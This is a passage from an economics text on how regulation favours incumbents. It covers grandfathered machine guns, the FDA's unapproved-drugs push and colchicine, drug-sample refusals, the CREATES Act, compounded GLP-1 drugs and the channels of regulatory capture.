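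## Exemptions for existing products and exclusive rights to old ones

When a government raises the standard for new products, it can exempt existing ones (grandfathering) or make them meet the new standard too. Congress exempted existing machine guns when it banned new ones in 1986, and an M16 rifle now sells for more than 40 times its price before the ban. In 2006 the FDA took the opposite approach and began pressing the makers of old, unapproved medicines to seek approval. The price of one such medicine, the gout drug colchicine, rose by a similar factor.

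### How an exemption gains value

In the earlier example, the market had nine firms, each earning just enough to cover its costs. Suppose the government exempts those nine from a safety rule that costs any new firm 20 a year. The exemption is worth nothing to them at first, because a tenth firm would lose money even without the rule.

Demand then grows to P = 120 − Q. Without the rule, two more firms would enter, and each of the eleven would make a profit of about 5 a year. With the rule, a tenth firm would earn 83 but owe 84, so it stays out, and the nine exempt firms each make a profit of 36.

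An exemption for existing products works similarly, except that the owners of the products collect the rent. If nobody may make more of them, new buyers can only bid up the price of those that exist.

### The machine guns of 1986

The National Firearms Act of 1934 required owners to register machine guns and put a $200 tax on each transfer. That was about the price of a Thompson submachine gun at the time, according to *Threat to American Freedom* (Williams, 2026), a report for a think tank that wants to dismantle the Act. Civilians could still buy new machine guns until 1986. That April, the House of Representatives was about to pass the Firearms Owners' Protection Act, which relaxed many of the 1968 gun rules. William Hughes, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed an amendment to stop civilians from acquiring any machine gun that was not already lawfully registered. The House adopted it by voice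 vote on April 10.

President Reagan signed the Act on May 19. The machine-gun ban took effect that day, while most of the Act's other provisions took effect 180 days later. But gunmakers had had more than five weeks' warning. Frank Iannamico, who writes about machine guns for *Small Arms Review*, says that many of them "worked overtime" to make and register guns before the deadline.

Since then the supply has been fixed, apart from guns that owners lose or destroy. In its *Data & Statistics*, ATF counts about 234,718 registered machine guns that private individuals could transfer as of June 2025. It warns that some no longer work or are held by government agencies.

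Old advertisements and recent sales show what happened to prices:

| Item | Before the ban | Later |
|---|---|---|
| M16 rifle | About $500 | $2,100 in 1992; $21,675 and $34,000 in May 2026 |
| MAC-10 or similar submachine gun | Under $200 | Low five figures |
| Auto sear for an AR-15 | As little as $29 | About $37,000 |

The older prices come from Iannamico's survey of dealers' advertisements. The online marketplace GunBroker (2026) lists the sale at $21,675, and its separate list of machine guns includes the one at $34,000. Inflation explains little of the rise, since by Iannamico's figures $500 in 1984 was equivalent to only $1,376 in 2022.

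The auto sear shows most clearly that buyers are paying almost entirely for the registration. It is a small metal part that lets a semiautomatic AR-15 fire continuously, and the law treats the part itself as a machine gun. Rock Island Auction Company, the source of the $37,000 price, describes a sear as an aluminium block with a serial number and some paperwork. In 2011, the company also sold a bare metal tube, registered as the receiver of a Sten submachine gun, for $3,163.

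Iannamico blames the internet more than the ban for the highest prices, because many Americans learned there that civilians could own machine guns. But more demand need not raise prices much if manufacturers can increase supply. Semiautomatic AR-15s also became far more popular, and new manufacturers made large numbers of them. The ban stopped makers of machine guns from doing the same, so the extra demand raised prices.

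### Who gained, and whether they asked for it

The largest gains went to people who already owned machine guns on May 19, 1986, including dealers and the small manufacturers that had rushed to register them. Prices doubled overnight, and by 1992 an M16 cost about four times as much as before the ban. From then until 2026 its price rose by roughly 7 to 9 percent a year, depending on which of the two recent sales is used. People who bought in 1992 therefore earned a reasonable return, but the price they paid the first owners already reflected much of the scarcity. Companies that might have made machine guns for civilians after 1986 lost that market.

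There is no good evidence that any seller sought the ban. Hughes had argued for an earlier version on grounds of crime, calling machine guns and silencers "the basic tools of racketeers, drug traffickers, and professional killers". Two former NRA lobbyists told NPR that Wayne LaPierre, later the organisation's head, was willing to accept the ban to get the rest of the Act passed (KPBS, *The Decades-Old Gun Ban That's Still On The Books*, 2013). Many NRA members were furious, and one of the lobbyists, Warren Cassidy, said they never forgave him. Neither this account nor Williams's mentions a dealer or manufacturer asking for the amendment, so the evidence falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture.

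Even a rent that nobody asked for can give its holders a reason to defend it. If each transferable machine gun were worth only $10,000, the whole stock would be worth about $2.3 billion, and repealing the ban would destroy most of that value. The economist Gordon Tullock called this kind of problem the "transitional gains trap". The first owners have already taken the profit, and later owners, who paid full price, would bear the loss if the rule ended.

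Gun-rights campaigners have not behaved as this theory predicts. In 2026 Representative Jimmy Patronis of Florida introduced the *Firearm Freedom Act*, which would repeal the ban. Gun Owners of America supports the bill and says it has fought the ban since 1986, even though repeal would wipe out much of the value of any machine guns its members own.

### The case for sparing existing guns

A machine gun from 1985 is as dangerous as one from 1987, so safety alone cannot justify treating them differently. The better argument for the exemption is that taking guns from people who had lawfully registered them would have been expensive and unpopular, and might have discouraged other gun owners from registering theirs.

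Buying the transferable guns would have been affordable in 1986. At $500 each, today's stock would have cost about $117 million, roughly a twentieth of the cost at $10,000 each. An exemption that raises prices therefore makes the policy harder to change later.

Congress could also have spared owners without creating a market in scarce guns. The House Judiciary Committee's *House Report No. 99-495* (1986) describes an August 1985 bill by the committee's chairman, Peter Rodino. The bill would have let owners keep their registered machine guns but not transfer them, and allowed the government to buy any they no longer wanted. Nobody would have gained from the shortage, because the large rent came from letting owners sell.

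The ban's safety benefit was probably modest at first. Robert Spitzer, a political scientist who studies gun laws, told NPR that the tax and registration rules of 1934 had already kept machine guns out of most civilian hands. When interest increased, the ban stopped the stock from growing, and today's prices keep out most casual buyers. That benefit is hard to separate from the rent because both come from the shortage.

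### Making old medicines qualify

Many medicines that had been on sale in the United States since before the drug laws of 1938 or 1962 had never gone through the modern approval process. In June 2006 the FDA launched the Unapproved Drugs Initiative, which required manufacturers to obtain approval for these products or take them off the market. The FDA said it would begin with the products that posed the greatest risk.

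A company that runs a trial on an old, unpatented drug pays the whole cost, but every other maker can benefit from the result. Suppose five companies each have a fifth of the market, and a $20 million trial would raise their combined profits by $50 million. Each company could expect to gain only $10 million, so none would pay for the trial alone. The FDA responded by letting the first company to win approval keep competitors out for a time. The American Hospital Association quotes an executive who put the exclusivity period at three to seven years, or up to 20 if the company also obtained a patent.

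Even without a formal exclusive right, the first company to win approval for a drug could have the market to itself for a while. Once the FDA had approved one version, it could order the unapproved versions off the market, and their makers needed approval to return.

### Colchicine

Doctors had used colchicine against gout for generations, and several American companies sold it cheaply without FDA approval. One company, URL Pharma, ran a trial with about 185 patients having a gout attack, comparing a placebo, the high dose doctors traditionally gave and a much lower dose. Pain fell by at least half within a day for about 38 percent of patients on the low dose, 33 percent on the high dose and 16 percent on the placebo. The low dose caused diarrhoea in 23 percent of patients and the high dose in 77 percent.

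The FDA approved URL Pharma's version of colchicine, Colcrys, in July 2009. The company received three years of exclusivity for treating gout attacks and seven years for familial Mediterranean fever, a rare inherited disease. In 2010 the agency ordered the makers of unapproved colchicine tablets to stop producing and shipping them. URL Pharma also obtained patents on ways of giving colchicine alongside other drugs, which helped extend its protection from competitors.

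Estimates of the price increase vary. *Addressing the challenge of high-priced prescription drugs*, a review of drug pricing, says that the price of 30 pills rose from less than $1 to almost $200. Another commonly quoted comparison is 9 cents a pill before and $4.85 after, or $2.70 and about $145 for 30 pills. By either estimate, the price of a drug that chemists already knew how to make rose more than fiftyfold.

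The FDA had found reports of 169 deaths associated with colchicine tablets, 117 of them in patients taking ordinary doses. About half of those 117 patients were also taking clarithromycin, an antibiotic that can raise colchicine to toxic levels. The trial gave doctors a good reason to prescribe lower doses, and approval gave them reliable instructions on dosing and on which drugs to avoid.

That evidence supports the new instructions more strongly than it supports removing every other maker from the market. Once the FDA knew that a lower dose worked and that combining the drug with clarithromycin was dangerous, it could have warned every doctor, whichever company's tablets they prescribed. Removing the other makers also stopped the sale of tablets whose quality and labels the FDA had never reviewed, but giving those makers a grace period to meet the same standard could have achieved much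 of that at a lower price to patients.

### Prices and shortages across the programme

Colchicine was an extreme case. *The FDA Unapproved Drugs Initiative* (Gupta et al., 2017) examined 34 drugs that the programme covered between 2006 and 2015, comparing the two years before each drug's approval, or other FDA action, with the two years after.

Among the 26 drugs with price data, the median price increase was 37 percent. The number of drugs with shortages rose from 17 to 25. The median shortage lengthened from 31 days to 217, though this increase fell just short of statistical significance. The study compares each drug with its own past, so its price figures would also include any general rise in the price of old generics. Citeline's *Drug Price Hikes, Shortages Follow FDA Crackdown On Unapproved Drugs* reports the FDA's objection that the study did not consider the initiative's broad impact.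 The objection is fair, because prices and shortages do not measure injuries avoided.

The study also found that nearly 90 percent of the drugs that gained approval relied on literature reviews or tests of absorption into the blood, without new clinical trials. This finding is harder for the programme's defenders to answer, because while colchicine's buyers at least got a useful trial for their money, buyers of most of the other drugs paid higher prices for little new evidence about whether the drugs worked.

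Later work also found price increases. Gunter, Kesselheim and Rome, in *Market Exclusivity and Changes in Competition and Prices*, linked the programme to higher prices and less competition, according to Healio's 2021 summary. Vizient, which negotiates purchases for hospitals, examined four long-used hospital drugs and found price increases of 525 to 1,644 percent after approval. Vizient's customers pay these prices, and four drugs are too few to represent the programme. Still, hospitals cannot easily do without some of the medicines involved. Daniel Kistner, a Vizient executive, notes that the FDA and his company consider several of them essential.

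In November 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was ending the initiative, citing higher prices and shortages among its reasons. The next administration withdrew that announcement in May 2021, saying it contained legal and factual errors. The FDA kept its power to act against unapproved drugs and said it would issue new guidance on how it would choose its targets.

### Other ways to pay for a trial

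Suppose a trial costs $20 million and patients take 50 million pills a year. Ignoring interest and lost sales, the company could recover its money over three years by adding about 13 cents to each pill. If exclusivity let it add $4 instead, it would collect $600 million. The reward depends on how much patients and insurers will pay, which has little to do with the cost of the trial.

The government could pay the $20 million itself and publish the results for every manufacturer to use. Competition would then keep the price low. Officials would have to choose which old drugs to test, though, and a company spending its own money might run a trial more cheaply. Each manufacturer would still need to show that it made the drug properly.

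Sharing the cost would avoid some of these problems. American pesticide law lets a later manufacturer rely on an earlier one's test data if it offers to pay compensation. A similar rule for old drugs could repay the company that ran the trial without giving it the whole market. The companies would probably argue about the amount, but three years of monopoly prices would cost patients more than a dispute over $20 million.

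### When each approach favours incumbents

An exemption helps incumbents most when demand is growing, exempt products last a long time and can be resold, and newcomers cannot offer a close substitute that meets the new rule. Machine guns met all these conditions. A government can limit the advantage by ending the exemption on a fixed date or when the owner sells the product.

Requiring old products to qualify again usually hurts most incumbents and helps one. Companies that had sold colchicine for years lost their market to the first company to win approval. The winner's advantage is largest when the regulator removes the other products before their makers have had time to qualify, or forbids those makers to rely on the first company's evidence. If every maker gets the same deadline and can use the same trial, the main advantage goes to companies with enough sales to cover the remaining cost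 of approval.

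## Safety restrictions used against generic and compounded drugs

The FDA ordered URL Pharma's competitors to stop making colchicine tablets. A brand company can also keep out a generic competitor without an FDA order, by refusing to sell it the few thousand pills of the original drug it needs for testing. Some brand companies have cited safety as their reason for refusing. Others have asked the FDA to block cheaper copies as unsafe, often shortly before those copies were due on the market.

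### Why a generic maker needs its competitor's pills

Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, said the tests comparing a generic with the original typically require 1,500 to 5,000 units of the original. The generic maker normally buys them from a wholesaler, so the brand company has no chance to object. But if the brand company controls every sale, it can refuse to sell to the generic maker, which then has no test results to send to the FDA.

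Refusing to sell pills to a generic maker is one of the cheapest ways to raise a rival's costs, because the brand company loses little more than the price of the pills. If a drug has sales of $1 billion a year and would lose 80 percent of that to generics, each month of delay preserves about $67 million in sales.

### Restricted drugs and the clause of 2007

Some drugs are too dangerous to sell without extra safeguards. The FDA approved the acne drug Accutane in 1982 with warnings against use in pregnancy, but reports of birth defects emerged the following year. Half a million prescribers then received letters repeating the warning. In 1988 the manufacturer introduced a programme of consent forms and pregnancy counselling.

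In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to require such programmes, called Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS). Some REMS only require the company to write a leaflet for patients or letters to doctors. The strictest ones limit who may prescribe, dispense or receive the drug, for example by requiring regular pregnancy tests. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* (2018) counts 72 active programmes in January 2018, 45 of them with such restrictions. Patients benefit from these restrictions because without them the FDA would have to keep some useful drugs off the market.

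The restrictions can also prevent generic makers from buying samples through wholesalers. A generic maker is not an authorised recipient, so a wholesaler that sold to it might break the terms of the REMS. The 2007 law forbids a brand company to use the restrictions "to block or delay approval" of a generic, but it did not require the company to sell samples, and a generic maker could only ask the FDA for help. From 2014 the agency offered to write to the brand company to confirm that the generic maker's tests were safe enough and that a sale would not violate the REMS, but it could not compel the sale.

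By March 2017 the FDA had received about 150 inquiries from generic makers that were having trouble getting samples. One of these companies, Amneal, told a Senate subcommittee that it had requested a restricted drug in December 2013 and still had none in June 2016, even though the brand company had signed a supply agreement by then.

A generic maker that did get samples could face a second delay. The law required it to share a single safety system with the brand company, so that doctors and pharmacies had to register only once. The two competitors had to agree on costs, liability and who would make decisions. The FDA could waive the requirement, but had done so only three times by March 2018. Janet Woodcock, then head of the FDA's drug centre, testified that some brand companies had withheld samples and prolonged these talks to impede competition. A lawyer speaking for brand companies replied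 that the talks were slow because they dealt with "important safety issues and a complex healthcare system".

### Celgene and the brand makers' defence

The best-known dispute concerned thalidomide, a sedative that had caused birth defects and so helped bring about the 1962 drug law. Celgene brought it back to treat a complication of leprosy, and later blood cancer, under a strict programme to prevent pregnancies. It sold a related cancer drug, lenalidomide, under similar controls. Celgene also patented the safety programme itself, so a competitor that wanted to copy the precautions might need Celgene's permission.

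The generic maker Mylan sued Celgene in April 2014, alleging that Celgene had refused for years to sell it samples of both drugs and had used safety as a pretext. Celgene denied this and paid Mylan $62 million in 2019 to settle, so no jury decided whether the refusals had broken the law.

Brand companies' general defence is that these drugs can do serious harm. According to the Congressional Research Service, they argue that a generic maker might not handle a drug safely, and that injuries could lead to lawsuits against the brand company, damage its reputation or prompt the FDA to tighten its REMS. The fear of lawsuits has some basis, because California's Supreme Court held in 2017 that a brand company could be liable to people injured by a generic if the brand company had written the inadequate warning on the label. But that liability arises once the generic is on sale, regardless of who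 supplied the samples.

The danger to a fetus is a strong reason to control how a generic maker uses thalidomide, but a weaker reason to refuse to sell it. A study in healthy volunteers can exclude anyone who might become pregnant, and the FDA was willing to check the study's safeguards in advance. A company concerned only about safety could have agreed to sell if the FDA approved those safeguards. Refusing after the FDA had approved them would be better evidence of a commercial motive than refusing before.

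### Daraprim, a closed system without a safety programme

Daraprim treats toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection that can be fatal. The FDA had not required a REMS for it. In 2015 Turing Pharmaceuticals, later called Vyera, bought the US rights from the only supplier and raised the list price from $17.50 to $750 a tablet. FDLI's *Federal Trade Commission v. Martin Shkreli* (2022) puts the average price after discounts at $228 to $305 between 2016 and 2019, which is at least 13 times the old list price.

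Vyera also moved Daraprim from retail pharmacies to closed distribution, which let it refuse sales to generic makers, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn. It signed exclusive contracts with suppliers of the active ingredient and paid distributors not to share their sales data, which might have shown competitors how large the market was.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and seven states sued Vyera, its founder Martin Shkreli and its former chief executive Kevin Mulleady. Vyera and Mulleady settled shortly before trial, FDLI reports, but Shkreli went to court. After a seven-day trial without a jury, the judge found in 2022 that he had violated federal and state antitrust law and that the scheme had delayed generic competition by at least 18 months. She banned him from the drug industry for life and ordered him to give up $64.6 million in profits. The Second Circuit appeals court upheld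 both orders in *Federal Trade Commission v. Shkreli*.

The Daraprim scheme is the best-proven case of a company restricting distribution to keep generics out, and it did not rely on safety regulation. Repealing the REMS law would therefore not have prevented it. But a REMS makes such a scheme harder to expose, because the company can point to a restriction that the FDA requires.

### How much did refusals cost?

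The generic industry sponsored the most quoted estimates. A 2014 study for its trade association estimated that misuse of REMS and other restricted distribution cost $5.4 billion a year, a third of it paid by the federal government. A later estimate counted 74 drugs with restricted distribution and $22.7 billion in sales. The sales figure shows how much business makers might have protected by refusing to sell samples, but not for how many of the 74 drugs they refused, or how much cheaper those drugs would otherwise have been.

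In 2012 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a bill to stop companies from using REMS to withhold samples, together with other measures to help cheaper drugs reach the market, would save federal health programmes $753 million over ten years. The industry study implies a federal cost of about $18 billion over the same length of time. Some of the difference arises because the bill covered only REMS drugs and did not address the shared-system talks. Even so, the industry's $5.4 billion is best read as an upper estimate.

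### The CREATES Act

In December 2019 Congress passed the CREATES Act, which gave generic makers the remedy that the 2007 law lacked. According to FDA's *Access to Product Samples*, a company that cannot get samples can now sue the brand company. If it wins, the court orders the brand company to sell the samples and pay the winner's legal costs. If the brand company had no legitimate business reason to refuse, the court can also impose a penalty of up to that company's revenue from the drug during the delay. Tying the cap to revenue matters because a small fixed fine would not have deterred a company that was preserving $67 million a month.

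The U.S. Code requires the generic maker to prove that it could not get enough of the drug on "commercially reasonable, market-based terms". For a drug with a restrictive REMS, it must first get authorisation from the FDA, which examines its safety precautions. The Act also protects the brand company from liability if the generic maker fails to follow adequate safeguards during testing. Congress thus answered both parts of the brand makers' defence without letting them decide who could have samples. Congress also made it easier for a generic maker to run its own comparable safety system if it could not agree on a shared one.

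The FDA had issued 60 authorisations to generic makers and denied two, according to an undated count in Citeline's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline*. This approval rate suggests that generic makers can usually design a safe enough study, but it does not show how many of them then received samples or brought a drug to market. The threat of a penalty may have persuaded some brand companies to sell samples without a lawsuit, which would leave no public record. The FDA has taken down its list of drugs that generic makers had complained about, saying that complaints should now go to the brand company and the courts.

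Some brand companies argue that the CREATES Act is open to abuse. In January 2024 Eisai, the maker of the Alzheimer's drug Leqembi, asked a Delaware court to rule that a company called NewLife could not sue it for refusing samples. Eisai doubted that NewLife intended to develop a copy itself, according to a commentary co-written by Ian Swan. According to an article in LSIPR, an intellectual-property magazine, a generic maker could repeatedly demand excessive amounts of a drug at wholesale prices. Makers of biosimilars worry instead about getting too few samples, because they need them from several batches with different expiry dates. Pink Sheet's *Is CREATES Act Equipped To Handle Biosimilar Complaints?* reports that a lawyer for the generic maker Teva questioned whether the Act would secure enough.

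### Petitions against generics

Anyone may file a citizen petition asking the FDA to take or refuse some action. A brand company can use one to argue that a generic needs more tests or a different label before approval. Michael Carrier and Daryl Wander (2012) found that the FDA denied 81 percent of brand companies' petitions against generics between 2001 and 2010. Of the petitions between 2011 and 2015 that could delay a generic's approval, brand companies filed 92 percent, and the FDA denied 92 percent of the total (Carrier and Carl Minniti 2016).

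A company may rationally file a petition that it expects to lose. If a petition costs $500,000 and a month's delay is worth $67 million, even a 1 percent chance of causing that delay justifies the expense. We would expect a high rate of denial if companies were making that calculation, but the rate does not prove that they were. A company might sincerely worry about a copy of its drug and still be wrong, and a few petitions did persuade the FDA.

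Denied petitions may also cause less delay than one would expect from their number. Since 2007 the FDA has been able to delay approval of a generic because of a petition only if public health requires it, and its reports to Congress have listed few such delays. Reviewers still spend time on petitions, and that burden is harder to measure.

The FTC has struggled to punish even persistent petitioning. It alleged that ViroPharma had made 43 filings with the FDA and brought three court cases to protect its antibiotic Vancocin, costing patients and insurers hundreds of millions of dollars. The FDA rejected ViroPharma's argument that generics needed trials in patients, and approved the generics in 2012, but the FTC did not sue until 2017. The courts dismissed the case without deciding whether the petitions were a sham, because the conduct had ended years earlier and the FTC had not shown that the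 company was about to repeat it.

### Suboxone

Suboxone treats opioid addiction. Its maker, Reckitt Benckiser, lost its exclusive right to sell the tablets in October 2009 and the next year introduced a patented film that dissolves under the tongue. A pharmacist who receives a prescription for the film cannot automatically substitute a generic tablet. Reckitt therefore stood to keep any patient whose doctor switched them to the film before generic tablets arrived.

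In September 2012 Reckitt announced that it would withdraw its tablets because young children were swallowing them by accident. On the same day it petitioned the FDA to refuse generic tablets not sold in child-resistant, single-dose packs. The FDA denied the petition in February 2013 and approved two generics. It wrote that the timing of Reckitt's announcement, so close to the expected arrival of generics, "cannot be ignored", and referred the matter to the FTC.

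In 2020 Indivior Solutions, part of the Indivior group that Reckitt had spun off to sell Suboxone, pleaded guilty to making false statements to the Massachusetts Medicaid programme about the film's safety around children. Indivior agreed to pay $600 million to resolve the criminal case and related civil claims. Reckitt had agreed in 2019 to pay up to $1.4 billion while denying wrongdoing. The FTC alleged more broadly that the move to film was a scheme to preserve a monopoly, but that allegation also ended in settlements, without a court finding.

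The tablets posed a real danger to children, which Reckitt could have reduced by wrapping each one separately, making it harder for a child to swallow several. Reckitt withdrew the tablets instead, which moved the remaining patients to the product that generics could not replace.

### Compounded weight-loss drugs

Novo Nordisk and Eli Lilly have made similar safety arguments against pharmacies that copy their weight-loss drugs, semaglutide (Novo's Ozempic and Wegovy) and tirzepatide (Lilly's Zepbound). Pharmacies have long mixed, or "compounded", medicines for patients whom the standard product does not suit. The FDA does not review these medicines before sale. In 2012 contaminated injections from a Massachusetts compounder killed more than 60 people. Congress tightened the law the following year and created a class of larger compounders, called outsourcing facilities, that must follow manufacturing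 standards and accept FDA inspections. These facilities may make a drug from its raw ingredient only if the drug is in shortage or the FDA has listed the ingredient as meeting a clinical need.

Semaglutide and tirzepatide went into shortage in 2022. Compounders sold copies for about $150 to $300 a month, while the branded drugs cost more than $1,000, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Moves to Permanently Close the Door on Compounded GLP-1s* (2026). A patient paying full price could save at least $700 a month with a copy, and each such patient was a potential sale for Novo or Lilly.

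In August 2024 Lilly asked the FDA to add tirzepatide to a planned list of drugs that are demonstrably difficult to compound, and Novo made the same request for semaglutide in October. Listing would stop pharmacists, doctors and outsourcing facilities from compounding the drugs, as Foley & Lardner (2024) explain. The ban would apply even during a shortage, when patients might have no other source. The FDA had proposed such lists but not yet created them when Venable's *Novo Nordisk Pushes for FDA Listing of Semaglutide Products* (2024) appeared.

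Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk asks FDA to prevent compounders from making copycat versions* quotes Novo pointing to the drug's complex formulation and delivery. Novo later sent the FDA test results that it said showed compounders were using inferior semaglutide. The Alliance for Pharmacy Compounding, the compounders' trade body, replied in *Novo to FDA* that Novo had done the testing itself and that the results were neither public nor peer-reviewed. For liraglutide, an older drug of the same type, Novo cited 44 reports of harm from unapproved versions since 2017, 38 of them serious and one fatal, according to BioSpace's *Novo Launches Citizen Petition to Block Compounded Victoza*. We cannot tell whether those versions were more dangerous than the approved drug without knowing how many people took them.

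Independent evidence shows that the risk is real. In a January 2026 letter to Boothwyn Pharmacy, FDA (2026) wrote that the company had distributed a tirzepatide injection that failed sterility testing, along with products whose strength differed from the label. *GLP-1 compounder issues recall for copycat Zepbound* (Gardner, 2026) reports that another compounder recalled its tirzepatide in October. These failures justify closer inspection of compounders and action against careless ones, but they do not establish Novo's and Lilly's larger claim that nobody can compound the drugs safely.

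The FDA has moved towards the outcome the manufacturers wanted, but for a different reason. FDA's *List of Bulk Drug Substances for Which There Is a Clinical Need* (2026), published in May, proposed excluding semaglutide, tirzepatide and liraglutide. The agency found no evidence that the approved products were medically unsuitable for some patients. One compounder had claimed that 5 to 15 percent of people are "hyper-responders" who need lower doses, but the study it cited did not mention such patients. The FDA did not consider price, and it did not address Novo's arguments about the safety and quality of the copies because it had already found no clinical need. The comment period closed at the end of June, and NABP (2026), the association of state pharmacy boards, later reported that the agency was reviewing the responses.

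Novo's lobbying against listing semaglutide is well documented in the comment and citizen petition it filed. But the FDA applied a clinical-need test that Congress had written in 2013, years before the shortage, and the compounders' evidence was poor. The agency also gave a reason beyond the safety of individual patients, writing that unnecessary compounding "would undermine the drug approval process". If a company could sell a copy without trials, fewer companies would pay for trials. That concern is legitimate, but acting on it means protecting the revenue of whoever ran the trials, so the public interest and the manufacturers' interest are hard to separate on this point.

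The FDA has also acted against individual sellers. It sent more than 55 warning letters in September 2025 over misleading advertising, and further batches of 30 and 25 in 2026. CBS News' *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?* reports that in September 2026 it warned a major pharmacy against making copies in "inordinate amounts". The telehealth company Hims & Hers dropped a compounded version of the Wegovy pill under legal threats, according to Fierce Healthcare's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding*. Yet *Compounders maintain a firm grip on the GLP-1 market* (Bilodeau, 2026) found that nearly one in five patients were still taking cheaper alternatives in July. At a health-industry conference in November, supporters of compounding still stressed access and price, while other experts raised serious concerns, according to *‘Selling and marketing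 snake oil’* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026).

In October 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, was more lenient towards pharmacies that compound certain other peptides, the broad class of molecules that includes semaglutide. Its *Enforcement Discretion Policy Regarding 503A Compounding Using Certain Peptide Bulk Drug Substances* (2026) said that HHS did not intend to act against them, citing strong interest and the lack of approved products. If safety were the only consideration, officials would probably be stricter about these peptides than about semaglutide, which companies have tested in large trials. The difference in treatment makes sense if compounding is meant to fill gaps that approved drugs leave. Under that principle, a company that wins approval for a drug also gains an argument for removing the compounded versions.

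## How regulated firms influence the rules, and when they want weaker ones

Novo Nordisk argued against compounded semaglutide in a public petition and a public comment. Companies also influence regulators in ways that leave less of a record, such as private meetings or the prospect of a job. In *Regulatory Capture*, Dal Bó (2006) reviewed the theories of how they do this, from supplying information to coercion, and called the evidence on the causes and effects of capture "scarce". Moss and Carpenter thought this was still broadly true in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the last chapter of their 2014 book.

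### Lobbying and donations

Lobbyists put a company's case to officials and legislators, and campaign money helps elect candidates who agree with the company. US companies have to disclose what they spend on federal lobbying, so the amounts are easy to count, but the effect of lobbying and donations is much harder to measure because donors tend to favour politicians who already agree with them or who are likely to win anyway.

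Fairshake, a campaign network funded by the cryptocurrency industry, claimed a success rate of about 92 percent in the 2026 midterm elections. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

To isolate the effect of lobbying, a study would need lobbying spending to change for reasons unrelated to the decision at stake. Carpenter and colleagues had no such change in their study of drug approvals. Other pressures can also change what an agency does. Moss and Carpenter describe research on mine safety in which new political appointees and public attention after accidents changed enforcement, whatever the industry wanted.

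### Information that only the industry has

Regulators often depend on companies for basic facts, as ATF did when it asked for help identifying which gunmakers its import proposal might hurt. A company that knows more than its regulator can influence a decision by choosing what to disclose, without offering money or a job. *A Theory of Soft Capture* models this kind of influence and describes the evidence for bribes and revolving doors as "scarce and inconclusive".

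If a product passes a safety test half the time and the company runs the test four times, the chance of at least one pass is 94 percent. A regulator who sees only that pass will think the product is safer than it is, even though the company has not lied. Making companies register every test before they run it would remove most of the advantage of showing only the passes.

A regulator can depend on industry for information without being captured. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose work Moss and Carpenter summarise, shows that decisions on complex subjects can appear to favour companies even when the regulator is trying to serve the public. The alternatives, banning the activity or leaving it unregulated, may be worse. Moss and Carpenter think that in US drug regulation the benefits of better information overcome the problem, because companies must produce evidence that might not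 otherwise exist.

### Jobs after government

A regulator who hopes to work for a company may treat it gently. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, two doctors at Oregon Health and Science University, tracked 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs from 2001 to 2010. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for the drug industry, according to KFF Health News. The Hospitalist reports that the true number may be higher because the researchers could not trace everyone's next job. BMJ Group's *Practice highlights "critical loophole" in the revolving door* reports that every FDA commissioner since 2000 has gone on to work for industry.

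These figures show how common such moves are, but not whether they affected any decision. Few employers besides drug companies need the skills of a cancer specialist who leaves the FDA, so many of these specialists would probably join drug companies even if every review had been impartial. To detect bias, researchers would need to compare how a reviewer treated a future employer's drugs with how they treated similar drugs from other companies.

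*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) compared US patent examiners' decisions on applications from their future employers with their decisions on other applications. The patent office assigns applications to examiners almost at random, and many examiners later join law firms that file applications. The study linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to their future employers, which implies a grant rate of between 76 and 79 percent, compared with a normal rate of about 68 percent.

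To test whether firms were just hiring patent examiners who already liked their work, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at other firms near the one that eventually hired the examiner. An examiner who wants to live in a particular city cannot know which firm there will have a vacancy, so they have a reason to please all of them. Examiners were lenient towards these firms too. The patents they granted to future employers also received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations, a common sign of lower quality.

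This is strong evidence that the hope of a job can bias individual decisions. Applications were assigned at random, so examiners could not have picked the easiest ones from firms they liked. The study does not show that the patent office would do better if it banned such moves, and Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that a ban could deter talented people from becoming examiners. They suspect that the bias is larger in agencies where industry pays far more than government. But an examiner's leniency on one patent is harder to notice than an FDA reviewer's leniency on a major new drug.

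Duchin and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, traced the careers of senior federal regulators and found that those who moved between government and business issued more regulation and enforced it more strictly, possibly because complicated rules make former regulators more valuable to the companies that must follow them. If so, the revolving door could encourage costly rules that favour large companies. But the finding is only a correlation, and companies may prefer to hire officials who are already strict.

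### Fees paid by regulated companies

Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees to review their applications. In fiscal 2025 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million, though a small company can usually have it waived on its first drug. Congress renews the system every five years, after the FDA and the industry negotiate the fees and the agency's targets for review times.

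The FDA keeps the fee even if it rejects the drug, so it has no direct financial reason to approve a particular product. Companies gain influence mainly through the fee negotiations, because the agency depends on the money to pay its reviewers. The deadlines that came with the fees may have done harm, since Carpenter found safety problems in drugs approved just before their deadlines. But Congress could have set the same deadlines for tax-funded reviews, so his finding does not show that the fees themselves made the FDA more lenient.

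### A shared outlook

Regulators may also come to see the world as the industry does. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this "cultural capture". Such regulators sincerely believe they serve the public best by doing what the industry wants.

Cultural capture is the hardest channel to test, because a captured official behaves the same way as one who agrees with an industry that happens to be right. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters. Later writers often blamed existing stations, which stood to gain from having fewer competitors, but Moss and his co-author Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence of improper influence. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision, because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts. A better test would track whether officials' views moved towards the industry's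 as they spent more time with it.

### Gun companies against dealer licensing

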